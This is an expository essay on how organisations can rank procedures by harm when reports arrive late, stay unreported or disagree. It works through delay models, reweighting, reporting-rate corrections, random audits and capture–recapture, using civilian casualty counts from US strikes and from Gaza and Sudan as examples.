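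Comparing procedures at the same age is much quicker. Three months after use, reports would have shown harm in 1.3 per cent of uses of the old procedure and 2.2 per cent of uses of the new one. These figures rank the procedures correctly, and the organisation does not need to know the mean delay. It does need a record of when each report arrived, and reports about both procedures must take equally long to arrive. The comparison also rests on few reports. With 1,000 uses of each procedure, the organisation would expect 13 reports about the old one and 22 about the new one, and chance would reverse the order about one time in 15.

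Waiting can also make the findings more accurate. The military's first finding on the Raqqa school was wrong, so a system that learned from it immediately would have learned the wrong lesson. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad simulated a learner whose labels were less likely to be wrong the longer it waited for them. The learner had a fixed deadline, so a longer wait left it with fewer usable examples. Its excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best available classifier, fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero with a moderate wait, then rose again as the examples ran short.

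A window has to apply to whole batches of cases, because the results that arrive quickly may be unlike the slow ones. *DATACUPID* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a model of a market for training data, where buyers test datasets and the results come back out of order. Its method numbers the tests in the order they began and uses only an unbroken run of results. If the second, third and fourth results are back but the first is missing, all three wait. Sun and colleagues proved that estimates made this way keep their stated accuracy even when delay depends on the result, provided that every result arrives within some maximum time. But one missing result holds up everything after it, so a single unresolved strike from March 2025 could block the lessons from every later one.

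### Modelling the delay

An organisation that cannot wait for late reports can estimate how much harm is still to be reported. In the example, people have reported 22 per cent of the new procedure's harm after three months. Dividing the reported rate of 2.2 per cent by 0.22 gives the true rate of 10 per cent.

The correction makes the estimate less certain. With 1,000 uses, the new procedure's corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, against 0.8 for the old one. Scaling up 22 reports to stand for 100 harmful uses also scales up any chance error in the 22.

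Assuming the wrong delay is more dangerous, because the ranking can still be wrong while appearing to allow for delay. Suppose that harm from the new procedure takes 24 months on average to come to light, but the organisation assumes 12 for both procedures. It would see harm in 1.2 per cent of the new procedure's uses and correct that to 5.3 per cent. Because this is below the old procedure's 6 per cent, the organisation would again wrongly rank the new procedure as safer.

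Delays could easily differ in this way. The department accepted two incidents from 2024 within a year. In one, aircraft sensors had observed the strike clearly in good weather. The other was an accident on a weapons range that US and partner forces reported themselves. Reports would probably arrive later for a procedure used mainly where nobody has a clear view.

The shape of the curve matters too. *Display advertising* (2017) describes how Chapelle estimates the delay and the conversion rate together by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. But the exponential curve gives extreme delays a very low probability. If the mean delay were 12 months, an organisation would need about 5,000 harmful uses to expect one report as late as the finding on Al Baghdadi. Later models estimate the shape from the data, but this requires more cases with known delays, and a new procedure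 has almost none.

### Reweighting and filling in

Another option is to give more weight to reports that were less likely to have arrived by now. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. A report of harm from a three-month-old use had a 22 per cent chance of arriving by now, so it counts as 1 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.5 harmful uses. A report from a 24-month-old use counts as about 1.2. The total is the same as in the simple correction, but the weights can vary by type of case, with one set for strikes on buildings and another for strikes on vehicles.

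Heavy weights also magnify the effect of false reports. One invented claim about a recent use would add 4.5 incidents to the estimate, so someone trying to discredit a new procedure would have the most effect by filing early.

The organisation could instead fill in each missing result with a prediction. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a learner that repeatedly picked two options and later received a result showing which was better. One version ignored each result until it arrived, another filled the gap with the learner's own current prediction, and the third reweighted the results that had arrived. The tests included simulated problems with 20 options and 29 tasks that involved finding the best of 500 prompts for a language model.

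Reweighting had the lowest total regret in both the simulations and the prompt tasks. The learner that filled in its own predictions did worse because it learned from them, which reinforced its mistakes. Similarly, a system learning from harm reports that already rated a procedure as safe would record the procedure's unresolved cases as probably harmless, and then treat those entries as further evidence of safety.

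This is good evidence against treating a guess as data, but the test conditions favored reweighting. Wang and colleagues gave the learner the probability that a result would arrive within the window, and that probability did not depend on the result. Neither condition is likely to hold for reports of harm. Their guarantee also weakens as that probability falls, with the upper limit on regret doubling if half as many results arrive in time.

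Filling in missing results can work if the prediction accounts for the fact that no result has arrived yet. In another of Gaikwad's simulations, positive results took six times as long to arrive as negative ones. Methods that discarded the missing cases or counted them as negative stopped improving at an excess error of about 0.025. Reweighting and filling in both brought the excess error down towards zero, and filling in needed fewer examples. Each filled-in value was the probability of a positive result given that nothing had arrived yet. The simulation supplied the true delays needed to calculate this probability, but a real organisation would have to estimate them.

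### Early proxies for harm

An organisation may also be able to measure something that appears sooner than a finding of harm. Advertisers, for example, see clicks within seconds but sales only hours or days later (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017, *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*). The result available first is often only a proxy for the one that matters. After a strike, the proxy could be damage that the planners did not expect. For a company, it could be the number of customers who contact it again within a week.

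Suppose unexpected damage follows half of harmful uses and 5 per cent of harmless ones. The old procedure, with a 6 per cent harm rate, would set off this alarm in 7.7 per cent of uses. The new one, with a 10 per cent harm rate, would set it off in 9.5 per cent, so the organisation could tell within days that the new procedure is more harmful. But suppose it uses the new procedure mostly against buildings, where aerial video shows less, and the alarm catches only a quarter of that procedure's harmful uses. The new procedure's alarm rate would then be 7 per cent, and it would look safer than the old one.

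A proxy for harm is useful only if it has the same relation to harm under each procedure. The organisation can test this on older cases with known outcomes, but not for a procedure too new to have any. Staff who know that their superiors are watching the proxy may also find ways to reduce it without reducing the harm.

The benefit of a good proxy, or early signal, depends partly on how many values it can take. Gaikwad cites a result by Esposito and colleagues in which regret grows with the square root of (*K* + min(*S*, *d*)) × *T*, where *K* is the number of options, *S* the number of values the signal can take, *d* the delay and *T* the number of rounds. If the signal has only three possible values, a delay of 1,000 rounds adds no more to this expression than a delay of three.

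### What delay costs by itself

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay adds to regret by taking a learning algorithm designed for immediate feedback and adding a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm calls for a result from an option, the system takes one from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using the option until a result comes in. The algorithm therefore runs just as it would without delay, and the expected regret is at most:

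regret without delay + the sum over all options of Δ × *G*

For each option, Δ is how much worse it is than the best option, and *G* is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at any one time. Suppose there are two procedures, and the worse one causes 4 more harmful uses per 100 and never has more than 500 results outstanding. Delay then adds at most 0.04 × 500 = 20 harmful uses in total, however long the organisation runs the system. If delays have no maximum but have a finite mean, the added harm keeps growing, but very slowly.

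This result requires each option's outcomes to follow fixed probabilities. If the outcomes can change in any way, for instance because an opponent adapts, delay multiplies the regret instead. For a typical algorithm, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, having up to 99 results outstanding makes the guaranteed limit on regret ten times as high. Joulani and colleagues did not rule out a better method for cases where the learner sees only the results of its own choices.

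### When harmful outcomes are the slow ones

The theorem also assumes that delay is independent of the outcome. Some options may be slower than others, but for any one option, good and bad results must take equally long. The queue then holds a fair sample of results in shuffled order. If harmful results take longer, the queue fills with harmless ones first.

Suppose the new procedure's harmless uses take an average of one month to clear, while its harmful uses still take an average of 12 months to confirm. After three months, the organisation has results for 95 per cent of the harmless uses but only 22 per cent of the harmful ones. Overall, 88 per cent of results are in, but the harm rate among them is 2.5 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Correcting this requires different weights for harmful and harmless outcomes. Leaving out the unresolved cases, or reweighting every result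 by the same 88 per cent, still gives 2.5 per cent.

Gaikwad's measure of effective coverage shows how far the share of results received can mislead. It is the proportion of the original uncertainty about outcomes that the records have removed, counting both the results that arrived and whatever the silence reveals about the rest. When all uses have the same overall chance of returning a result in time, it is:

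*η* = 1 − (1 − *q*) × *H*₀ / *H*

Here *q* is the share of results that have arrived, *H* is the uncertainty about a use before anyone knows anything about it, and *H*₀ is the uncertainty about a use whose result is still missing. *H* and *H*₀ are measured as entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when harm and no harm are equally likely.

If delay is unrelated to harm, *H*₀ equals *H* and coverage equals *q*. If all the uses without a result have the same outcome, *H*₀ is zero and coverage is complete, however few results have arrived. In the example, coverage is about 75 per cent, well below the 88 per cent of results received, because the organisation is much less sure about the unresolved uses than it was about a typical use at the start. Before any results came in, it could have guessed "harmless" for any use and been right 90 per cent of the time. Among the uses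 still unresolved after three months, about 63 per cent were harmful.

The absence of a report can also carry enough information to raise coverage. In the Criteo log, Gaikwad's estimates imply coverage of about 45 per cent 12 hours after a click and 98 per cent after 30 days, by which time a customer who has not bought anything almost certainly will not. In a simulation where half of the labels always arrived, the learner needed 1.87 times as many examples when delay revealed nothing about the outcome as when it revealed the most. The predicted figure, based on the ratio of the coverage figures, was 1.73.

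Effective coverage is the information available to a learner that already knows how delay depends on harm. Gaikwad leaves open how to estimate that relationship from incomplete records. An organisation would need to know how long reports of harmful cases take to arrive, but those are the reports it is still waiting for. Old cases can help if the reporting process has not changed.

The organisation can pay to settle some cases early. Gaikwad shows that immediately settling *B* randomly chosen cases adds *B* to the effective number of examples. In simulations, the learner did even better when it chose cases that were likely to stay unresolved and on which its candidate models gave different predictions. But these cases are unrepresentative, so the organisation cannot use them directly to estimate the overall harm rate. It can estimate that rate from a random sample if the assessors finish every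 case, including the hard ones.

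## Allowing for harm that nobody reports

Waiting longer for reports does not reveal harm that nobody will ever report. Suppose the organisation in the running example has received every report it will get. Its records show harm in 4.0 per cent of uses of procedure A and 4.8 per cent of uses of procedure B, so it prefers A, although the true rates are 10 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B.

The records reverse the order because only 40 per cent of A's harmful uses are reported, against 80 per cent of B's. A's other 60 harmful uses are among its 160 unresolved cases, so 60 per cent of its harmful uses stay unresolved, compared with 11 per cent of its harmless ones. This is outcome-dependent missingness, and leaving out the unresolved cases does not correct it. The records would then show harm in 40 of A's 840 remaining uses (4.8 per cent) and 48 of B's 980 (4.9 per cent), so A would still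 look slightly safer.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data of the same kind would make the organisation surer of the wrong answer. With 1,000 uses of each procedure, the reported harm rates would fall in the right order by chance about one time in five. With 10,000 uses of each, that would happen only about three times in 1,000. The usual confidence interval for A would also narrow around 4.0 per cent, because it allows for chance but not for unreported harm.

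The mistake can become permanent if the organisation retires the procedure that looks worse. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, simulated a choice among three options over 60,000 rounds. Successes from the best option and failures from the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. A standard method that drops an option once it looks clearly worse dropped the best one, and its shortfall against always choosing the best option then grew until the simulation ended. Another standard method never drops an option, but it favoured the worse ones early on and did not make up the loss. If the late results had never arrived, even this second method would have had no evidence to correct its early preference.

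### Two worlds with the same records

Someone might hope that a cleverer analysis of the same records would reveal the right order. Two possible worlds show why it cannot:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's records: confirmed, cleared, unresolved | 40, 800, 160 | 40, 800, 160 |
| Harmful uses among A's unresolved cases | 60 | 0 |
| A's true harm rate | 10% | 4% |
| B's true harm rate | 6% | 6% |
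| Better procedure | B | A |

B's records are also the same in both worlds, so an organisation that has only the records must act the same way in both. If it always uses A, it causes 40 more harmful uses per 1,000 than necessary in World 1. If it always uses B, it causes 20 more than necessary in World 2. The best it can do is use A a third of the time, which limits the excess to about 13 per 1,000 in either world. That excess continues as long as the organisation relies on these records.

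The records limit A's rate to between 4 per cent (if none of its unresolved cases were harmful) and 20 per cent (if all of them were), and B's to between 4.8 and 6.8 per cent. Han traces bounds of this kind to work by Charles Manski in 1989. Such bounds show which rate is higher only when the two ranges do not overlap, and here B's range lies entirely inside A's.

### When no learner can succeed

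Lancewicki and colleagues studied the general form of this problem, in which the delay may depend on the outcome and may be infinite. They proved that a learner can still find the best option if nearly all results arrive within some finite time. When the better of two options beats the other by Δ, their guarantee allows up to Δ/4 of the results to be missing. In the running example Δ is 0.04, so at least 99 per cent of results would have to arrive, but only 84 per cent arrive for A and 98 per cent for B.

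They also proved a lower bound on the loss. If a share 2Δ of results takes *d* rounds to arrive, there are two situations that look identical until then, and any learner loses at least Δ*d*/2 in one of them. This left open what happens when the missing share is between Δ/4 and 2Δ.

Han's theorem of November 2026 puts the dividing line at Δ itself. Its conditions are as follows, where a success means a use that caused no harm:

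- There are *K* options, at least two, and one of them beats all the others by the same gap Δ, which is no more than 1/8.
- For every option, half of all uses report a success at once, a share ½ − Δ report a failure at once, and a share Δ never report.
- There are *K* possible worlds. In world *j*, all the unreported uses of option *j* are successes, and all the unreported uses of the other options are failures.

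Then for any learner and any number of rounds *T*, the regret *R* satisfies:

max over *j* of *R*(*T*, world *j*) ≥ (1 − 1/*K*) × Δ × *T*

Once the unreported share is as large as the gap Δ between the options, every learner's regret grows steadily in at least one world that fits its records. The reports look the same in every world, so with *K* options a learner can pick the best one, averaged over the worlds, in only one round out of *K*. Each remaining round adds Δ to its regret. With two options and a gap of 0.04, this averages 20 unnecessary harmful uses per 1,000.

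The theorem describes the worst case, so a learner may do well in some worlds by luck or because the learner's assumptions happen to fit. A second part of the theorem covers a missing share just below the gap. Han gives two situations with a gap of 1/8 in which reports from the worse option arrive immediately more than 7/8 of the time, yet any learner's regret is at least *T*/32 in one of them. But these situations have to change as *T* grows, with the missing share moving closer to 1/8.

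Learning is possible in any fixed situation where each worse option's missing share is smaller than its gap, and Han's method then keeps regret growing only with the logarithm of *T*. The method provisionally counts every missing result as a success, so only hidden failures can bias its estimates. Whether an organisation should treat unresolved cases as harmless is a separate policy question. Han's guarantee does not cover the running example, because it would require fewer than 40 unreported harmful uses of A per 1,000, and there are 60.

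Unreported successes cause the opposite error. Han tested this with four models that recognise handwritten digits. In one version, the learner received reports of every mistake by the best model but only about 5 per cent of its correct answers. The model was about 97.5 per cent accurate, yet its accuracy among the reported results would settle at 66.1 per cent, below that of the two least accurate models. A company that hears mainly from dissatisfied customers has records like these.

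### Correcting by the reporting rate

An organisation can get past the theorem only with information from outside its ordinary records. The most useful single figure is the reporting rate. Let *p* be the true harm rate, *q* the reported one, *s* the reporting rate and *f* the share of harmless uses that the records wrongly show as harmful. Reports of harm come from both kinds of use:

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

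Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for AI models that grade other models' answers. In the running example *f* is zero, so the corrected rates are 0.040 ÷ 0.40, or 10 per cent, for A and 0.048 ÷ 0.80, or 6 per cent, for B, which restores the correct order.

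Even a low rate of false reports can noticeably raise the estimated rate of harm, because harmless uses are so common. If assessors wrongly confirmed harm in 1 per cent of A's harmless uses, the recorded rate would be 4.9 per cent instead of 4.0. An organisation that ignored *f* would then estimate A's true rate at 12.3 per cent.

The organisation also has to measure *s* separately for each procedure. Across both procedures, it has confirmed 88 of 160 harmful uses, or 55 per cent. Applying that rate to both would give 7.3 per cent for A and 8.7 per cent for B, which would leave the order wrong and nearly double the apparent gap.

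Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, graded their responses. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
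| Grader's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. *s* − *f* was about 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use, because no formula can make up for reports that are so weakly related to the truth.

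Reporting rates for harm vary by place as well as by procedure. They depend on whether journalists can work in the area, whether residents have phone service and are free to speak, and whether the victims were indoors. The official tally for Iraq shows how strongly these rates affect estimates of harm. Common Dreams (2017) put the strikes in which the coalition admitted civilian deaths at 89 out of more than 14,000, or about 0.6 per cent. If the rate of one in five from Khan and Gopal's survey of strike sites held across Iraq, the coalition's reporting rate would be about 3 per cent of the strikes that killed civilians. Using 3 per cent for a district where the coalition recorded 6 per cent would double that district's estimated harm. A false-report rate of 0.3 per cent would lower the corrected figure for Iraq from 20 to 11 per cent.

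To measure *s*, the organisation needs either a set of harmful cases that it found without relying on reports or overlapping lists kept by different bodies. Small sets give imprecise estimates. If it had 20 such cases for A and eight had been reported, the reporting rate would be 40 per cent, give or take 11 points, and A's corrected rate could plausibly be between 8 and 14 per cent. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 checked cases for each of two options were too few to show which was better.

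Errors in *f* can even produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used only three cases to estimate how often a checker raised false alarms about one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The correction also fails when there are no reports at all. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with AI agents, so the corrected rate was at most zero, even though human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. Khan gave a similar example in an interview with Airwars. The coalition had admitted none of the 75 civilian deaths caused by the 103 surveyed strikes.

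### When the reporting rate is unknown

An organisation that hasn't measured its reporting rate can still test how much its conclusion depends on that rate. Medical researchers do this when trials leave out unwelcome results. In *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis*, Burgwinkel, Fontana and Held (2026) fill in the missing results as if they were like the reported ones. They then reweight these guesses using an assumed link between a result and its chance of being reported, and repeat the analysis for different strengths of that link. In their clinical data, the treatments looked less effective after the adjustment.

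A simple version works for the running example. Among A's resolved cases, the odds of harm are 40 to 800, or 1 to 20. Suppose the odds are some multiple higher among unresolved cases, with the same multiple for both procedures:

| Odds of harm in unresolved cases, compared with resolved ones | A's estimated rate | B's estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 times | 5.5% | 5.0% |
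| 5 times | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| 12 times | 10.0% | 5.6% |

A looks safer only if harm is almost equally likely in resolved and unresolved cases. The order changes once the odds of harm are about a quarter higher in unresolved cases, and for A they are actually 12 times as high. The organisation cannot tell from the table which row is correct, but the table shows that the preference for A depends on a very fragile assumption.

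A second kind of evidence can sometimes identify the right row. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) uses what statisticians call a shadow variable. This is something that varies with the outcome but, once the outcome is fixed, has no influence on whether anyone reports it. Suppose local hospitals saw extra admissions after 70 per cent of A's confirmed harmful uses and 10 per cent of its cleared ones. If they also saw extra admissions after 52 of the 160 unresolved uses, or 32.5 per cent, the share of those uses that were harmful would be:

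(0.325 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.375

The calculation gives 60 harmful uses, which is correct. But the condition about reporting is hard to meet. Journalists and assessors also look at hospital records, so harm that sends people to hospital is more likely to be confirmed. If only 40 per cent of the unresolved harmful uses had led to extra admissions, the same calculation would give 30 instead of 60.

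### Random audits

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which a checker draws cases at random and investigates each one until it is settled. If the organisation audits 16 of A's 160 unresolved cases, it should find about six harmful ones. It then scales that share up to all 160 and adds the 40 confirmed cases:

(40 + 160 × 6/16) / 1,000 = 10 per cent

The margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. B's rate cannot exceed 6.8 per cent, even if all 20 of its unresolved cases were harmful. An audit of this size would estimate A's rate above that figure about 98 times in 100. So 16 investigations can usually show that A's rate is higher than B's, which no number of further unaudited uses could do. They also help distinguish between the two scenarios described earlier. If 60 harmful uses were hidden among the 160, the chance of drawing 16 cases and finding no harm would be about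 one in 3,000.

A larger audit would reduce the margin, to about 1.1 points with 40 cases and 0.6 with 80. The organisation can also use the result to calculate A's reporting rate, which is 40 per cent (40 confirmed cases out of an estimated 100). It can use that rate to correct later reports about A until the way people report or assess harm changes.

The checker has to draw the cases at random. Suppose the checker instead picks the 16 cases that are easiest to investigate, and only 10 per cent of such cases were harmful. The checker would find one or two harmful cases, and A's estimated rate would be about 5.6 per cent, below B's true rate. Picking the cases with the most forceful complaints would probably make the estimate too high.

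Cleared cases need auditing too. The running example assumes that all 800 of A's cleared uses were harmless, but a clearance can be wrong, as it was when the US military at first cleared the strike on the Raqqa school. The New York Times later sent reporters to a sample of the places where the military had dismissed or accepted reports of civilian deaths. In Afghanistan they also visited places missing from the military's files. Altogether they found hundreds of uncounted deaths. Mistakes among cleared cases may be rare, so finding them takes larger samples. If an audit of 100 cleared uses of A found no harm, up to about 3 per cent of all 800 could still be harmful, which would add 2.4 percentage points to A's rate.

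An audit can also be combined with the ordinary reports. One method in Fiedler's study started from the cases that people had checked for each model and used the grader's marks only to refine the result. On the biology questions, it put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, just outside that interval. Fiedler ran this method with two graders and two sizes of checked sample, and three of the four intervals did not contain the true figure.

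A random draw requires a full list of uses, including those nobody complained about, because an audit of allegations alone would miss any harm that was never alleged. The survey in *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) came close to an audit of strikes, but it covered fewer than 1 per cent of the coalition's strikes in Iraq. If the sample had been random, the rate of one in five would have had a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 28 per cent, and even the bottom of that range is nearly 20 times the official rate. But the sample was not random, and Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that it included part of densely populated East Mosul, so the rate may have been lower elsewhere.

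Official records can be too vague to serve as the list that checkers draw from. Khan told Airwars that the coalition's daily summaries placed about 450 strikes "near Qayyarah", a label that covered a whole district. A checker could draw one of those entries at random and not know where to go. Better lists need someone to maintain them, and Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has scrapped a records database.

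### Sites that nobody can reach

A random draw will include some cases in places that investigators cannot enter. Replacing them with easier cases would bring back the original bias, because the danger in those places may also have stopped reports from getting out. It is better to keep them in the sample and calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose the organisation draws 16 of A's unresolved cases, settles 12 and finds four of those harmful. A's rate would be 8 per cent if the other four were all harmless and 12 per cent if they were all harmful. Both figures are above B's maximum of 6.8 per cent. Each unreached case widens the range by one percentage point, so with eight of them the range might run from 7 to 15 per cent. The lower end would then be so close to B's maximum that sampling error could easily reverse the ranking of A and B.

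Remote evidence can narrow the range. Satellite images from before and after a strike can show which building was hit and roughly when, which helps match an allegation to a particular strike. This might have helped with the Mosul case that assessors closed after looking at the wrong neighbourhood. But an image of a collapsed house does not show who was inside. Even aerial video, which covers the moment of the attack, missed the casualties in 19 of the 21 Afghan cases. At that rate, an audit relying on video would find, on average, fewer than one of the six harmful cases in the sample of 16.

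Interviews can provide much of the information that images lack, as they did for the Raqqa school. Neighbours, relatives and medical staff may know who was in a building and whether any of them were fighters. A third party, such as a local human rights group, can often speak to people who would not talk to the armed force that carried out the strike, and can telephone those who have fled. Interviews work less well if a strike killed a whole household, or if witnesses fear whoever controls the area. Interviewers should ask how each witness knows what happened, since someone repeating a social media post adds no new evidence.

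The organisation can test a remote method by using it at sites that investigators can also visit. Suppose that remote interviews detect 80 per cent of the harmful cases at those sites and wrongly indicate harm in 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If the interviews then indicate harm in 35 per cent of the unreachable cases, the correction formula gives a true share of (0.35 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 40 per cent. This assumes that the interviews work equally well at reachable and unreachable sites, which a larger test at the reachable sites would not confirm. If the interviews detected only 60 per cent of the harm at the unreachable sites, the true share would be about 55 per cent.

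## Combining counts that disagree

When nobody can carry out an audit, an organisation may still have several counts of the same harm, kept by different bodies. It can use the overlap between them to help estimate how many incidents they all missed, but only if it compares individual incidents instead of totals.

### Why averaging totals fails

Averaging helps when two sources measure the same thing and make unrelated errors. But totals for a whole campaign often differ because the sources recorded different incidents. If two groups each record 10 real incidents and have none in common, the average is 10, but at least 20 incidents took place.

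Averaging Airwars' minimum of 224 deaths in the 2025 Yemen campaign with the official count of 153 gives about 189. Almost all of the difference between the two counts comes from incidents that the military has not accepted. If they all happened as reported, the toll is at least about 220, and if none did, it is about 150. A figure of 189 would be right if about half of the deaths in those incidents were real, but the two totals are no evidence that they were. Including the 213 deaths recorded by Mwatana for Human Rights would make the average even harder to interpret, because that count begins 15 months before the campaign.

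### Matching incident by incident

The alternative is to put every source's entries into one table and work out which of them describe the same event. Researchers usually match people by name and incidents by date and place. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* linked two sets of records from Gaza by identity number or, if that failed, by name, allowing for different spellings. Strikes have no identity numbers, and a strike near midnight may appear under two dates, so some matches will be doubtful. The table should mark these, because a wrong match leaves an incident out of the count and a missed match counts one twice.

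Each row should also show what every source said, what evidence it had and how it learned of the incident. Here is such a record for the strike on Sanaa on 6 April 2025:

| | Airwars | Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 3–4 | 5 |
| Evidence | Local sources, which reported that the dead included at least three children of the sheikh whose home was hit | Intelligence, imagery and public reports, with no site visit or witness interviews |
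| How the case arrived | Public reports | Referral from Airwars |

The combined entry is three to five deaths, with little doubt that the strike killed civilians. The record should keep each version of a figure with its date. By August 2026, Airwars's summary of the incident also gave five deaths. If Airwars took that number from the official report, its agreement with the report is not independent confirmation.

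### Estimating what every list missed

A matched table still leaves out incidents that no source recorded. Capture–recapture estimates their number from the overlap between lists. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

In the running example, the organisation has confirmed 40 harmful uses of procedure A. Suppose a local group, working independently, has listed 60, and 24 uses appear on both lists. The organisation has therefore found 24 of the group's 60, or 40 per cent. If it was equally likely to find the harmful uses that the group missed, its 40 cases are 40 per cent of all harmful uses, so there were 100. In general:

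*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *N* is the estimated number of harmful incidents, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 76 different incidents, so an estimated 24 are on neither. The calculation also gives the organisation's reporting rate, 40 per cent, without an audit.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and breaking any of them moves the estimate away from the true figure of 100:

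| Assumption | Example of a failure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists cover the same period and area | The group's list includes 15 earlier incidents | 75 × 40 / 24 = 125 |
| Every entry is real | The group's list includes 10 false reports | 70 × 40 / 24 ≈ 117 |
| The matching is correct | The researchers overlook 4 of the 24 matches | 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 |
| Neither list affects the other | The group refers 10 more of its cases to the organisation, which confirms them | 60 × 50 / 34 ≈ 88 |

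The formula can also fail if some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 500 incidents, 100 large and 400 small. Each list contains 90 of the large ones, with 81 in common. One list contains 200 of the small ones and the other 100, with 50 in common. Applied to everything at once, the formula gives 290 × 190 / 131, or about 421. Large incidents make up most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Applied to each size separately, the formula gives 100 and 400, which is correct. But researchers can only separate incidents by features they have recorded.

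Two lists alone cannot show whether they are independent. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" without some added assumption, because the cases on no list may be quite unlike the others. An organisation can at least test how much the assumption matters. Let *θ* be the odds that an incident on the group's list is also on the organisation's list, divided by the odds that an incident not on the group's list is on the organisation's. The number of incidents on neither list is then 24 × *θ*. The same two lists fit a total of 100 if *θ* is 1, which means the lists are independent, 172 if it is 4, and 88 if it is one half.

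### The Yemen calculation

For Yemen in 2025, Airwars lists 30 incidents (its figure is a minimum), the military accepts three, and all three are on Airwars' list. The formula gives:

*N* = 30 × 3 / 3 = 30

Airwars had referred all three incidents on the official list to the military, so each was already on Airwars' own list. The estimate would therefore be 30, implying that Airwars missed nothing, whether US strikes had killed civilians in 30 incidents or in 300.

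*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (Bhuyan and Chatterjee, 2022) describes this kind of fault, in which being on one list directly causes entry on another. More official findings may not correct it. If the 15 incidents that the Department of War was still assessing are all on Airwars' list, and the department accepts them, the calculation becomes 30 × 18 / 18, which is still 30.

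Even an independent list of three incidents would be too short, because the estimate would be 45 if Airwars had two of them and 90 if it had only one. Mwatana's 46 incidents would make a more useful second list, once researchers had removed those from before March 2025 and checked how many came from the same original posts.

### Using three lists

With three lists, researchers can allow for links between some of them. In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* (2019), Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues used lists from the Independent Movement, the Sudan Doctors' Union and an anonymous website called "Lest We Forget". They matched the dead by name, gender, date, place, cause of death and, for those shot, the location of the wound. By the end of February 2019, the lists contained 69 people.

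The researchers then fitted eight models, each with different assumptions about which pairs of lists were linked, and gave more weight to models that fitted the overlaps better. Five of them show how much the answer varied:

| Links assumed | Deaths on no list (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (1–4) | 4% |
| Independent Movement with the website | 5 (2–12) | 53% |
| Independent Movement with both others | 16 (3–127) | 18% |
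| Website with both others | 2 (0–9) | 17% |
| All three pairs | 7 (1–81) | 4% |
| **Weighted average of all eight** | **6 (2–31)** | |

Two models with almost the same weight estimate 16 and two unlisted deaths. Averaging them is more honest than choosing one, but the average cannot correct a fault that all the models share. Three lists produce only seven visible patterns, such as "on the first and third lists only", while a model that allows every possible link between the lists has eight unknowns. Researchers therefore have to assume that one kind of link is absent, usually the one that involves all three lists together. Dahab and colleagues acknowledge that all three lists may have missed deaths in small towns because they drew on too few contacts there.

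### The estimates for Gaza

The best-known recent use of the method concerns deaths in Gaza after 7 October 2023. In *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025) compared three lists: the Health Ministry's hospital records, an online survey run by the ministry, and obituaries on social media. They also averaged the results of several models and allowed for characteristics that made a person more likely to be listed. Their study built on work by Airwars, which had compared names from public sources with the official lists.

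Researchers estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza by 30 June 2024, with a 95 per cent interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The health ministry counted 37,877 for the same period, according to The Lancet's press release *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*. The press release mistakenly puts the estimate 41 per cent above the count. The estimate is about 70 per cent above the count, and 41 per cent is how far the count falls below the estimate.

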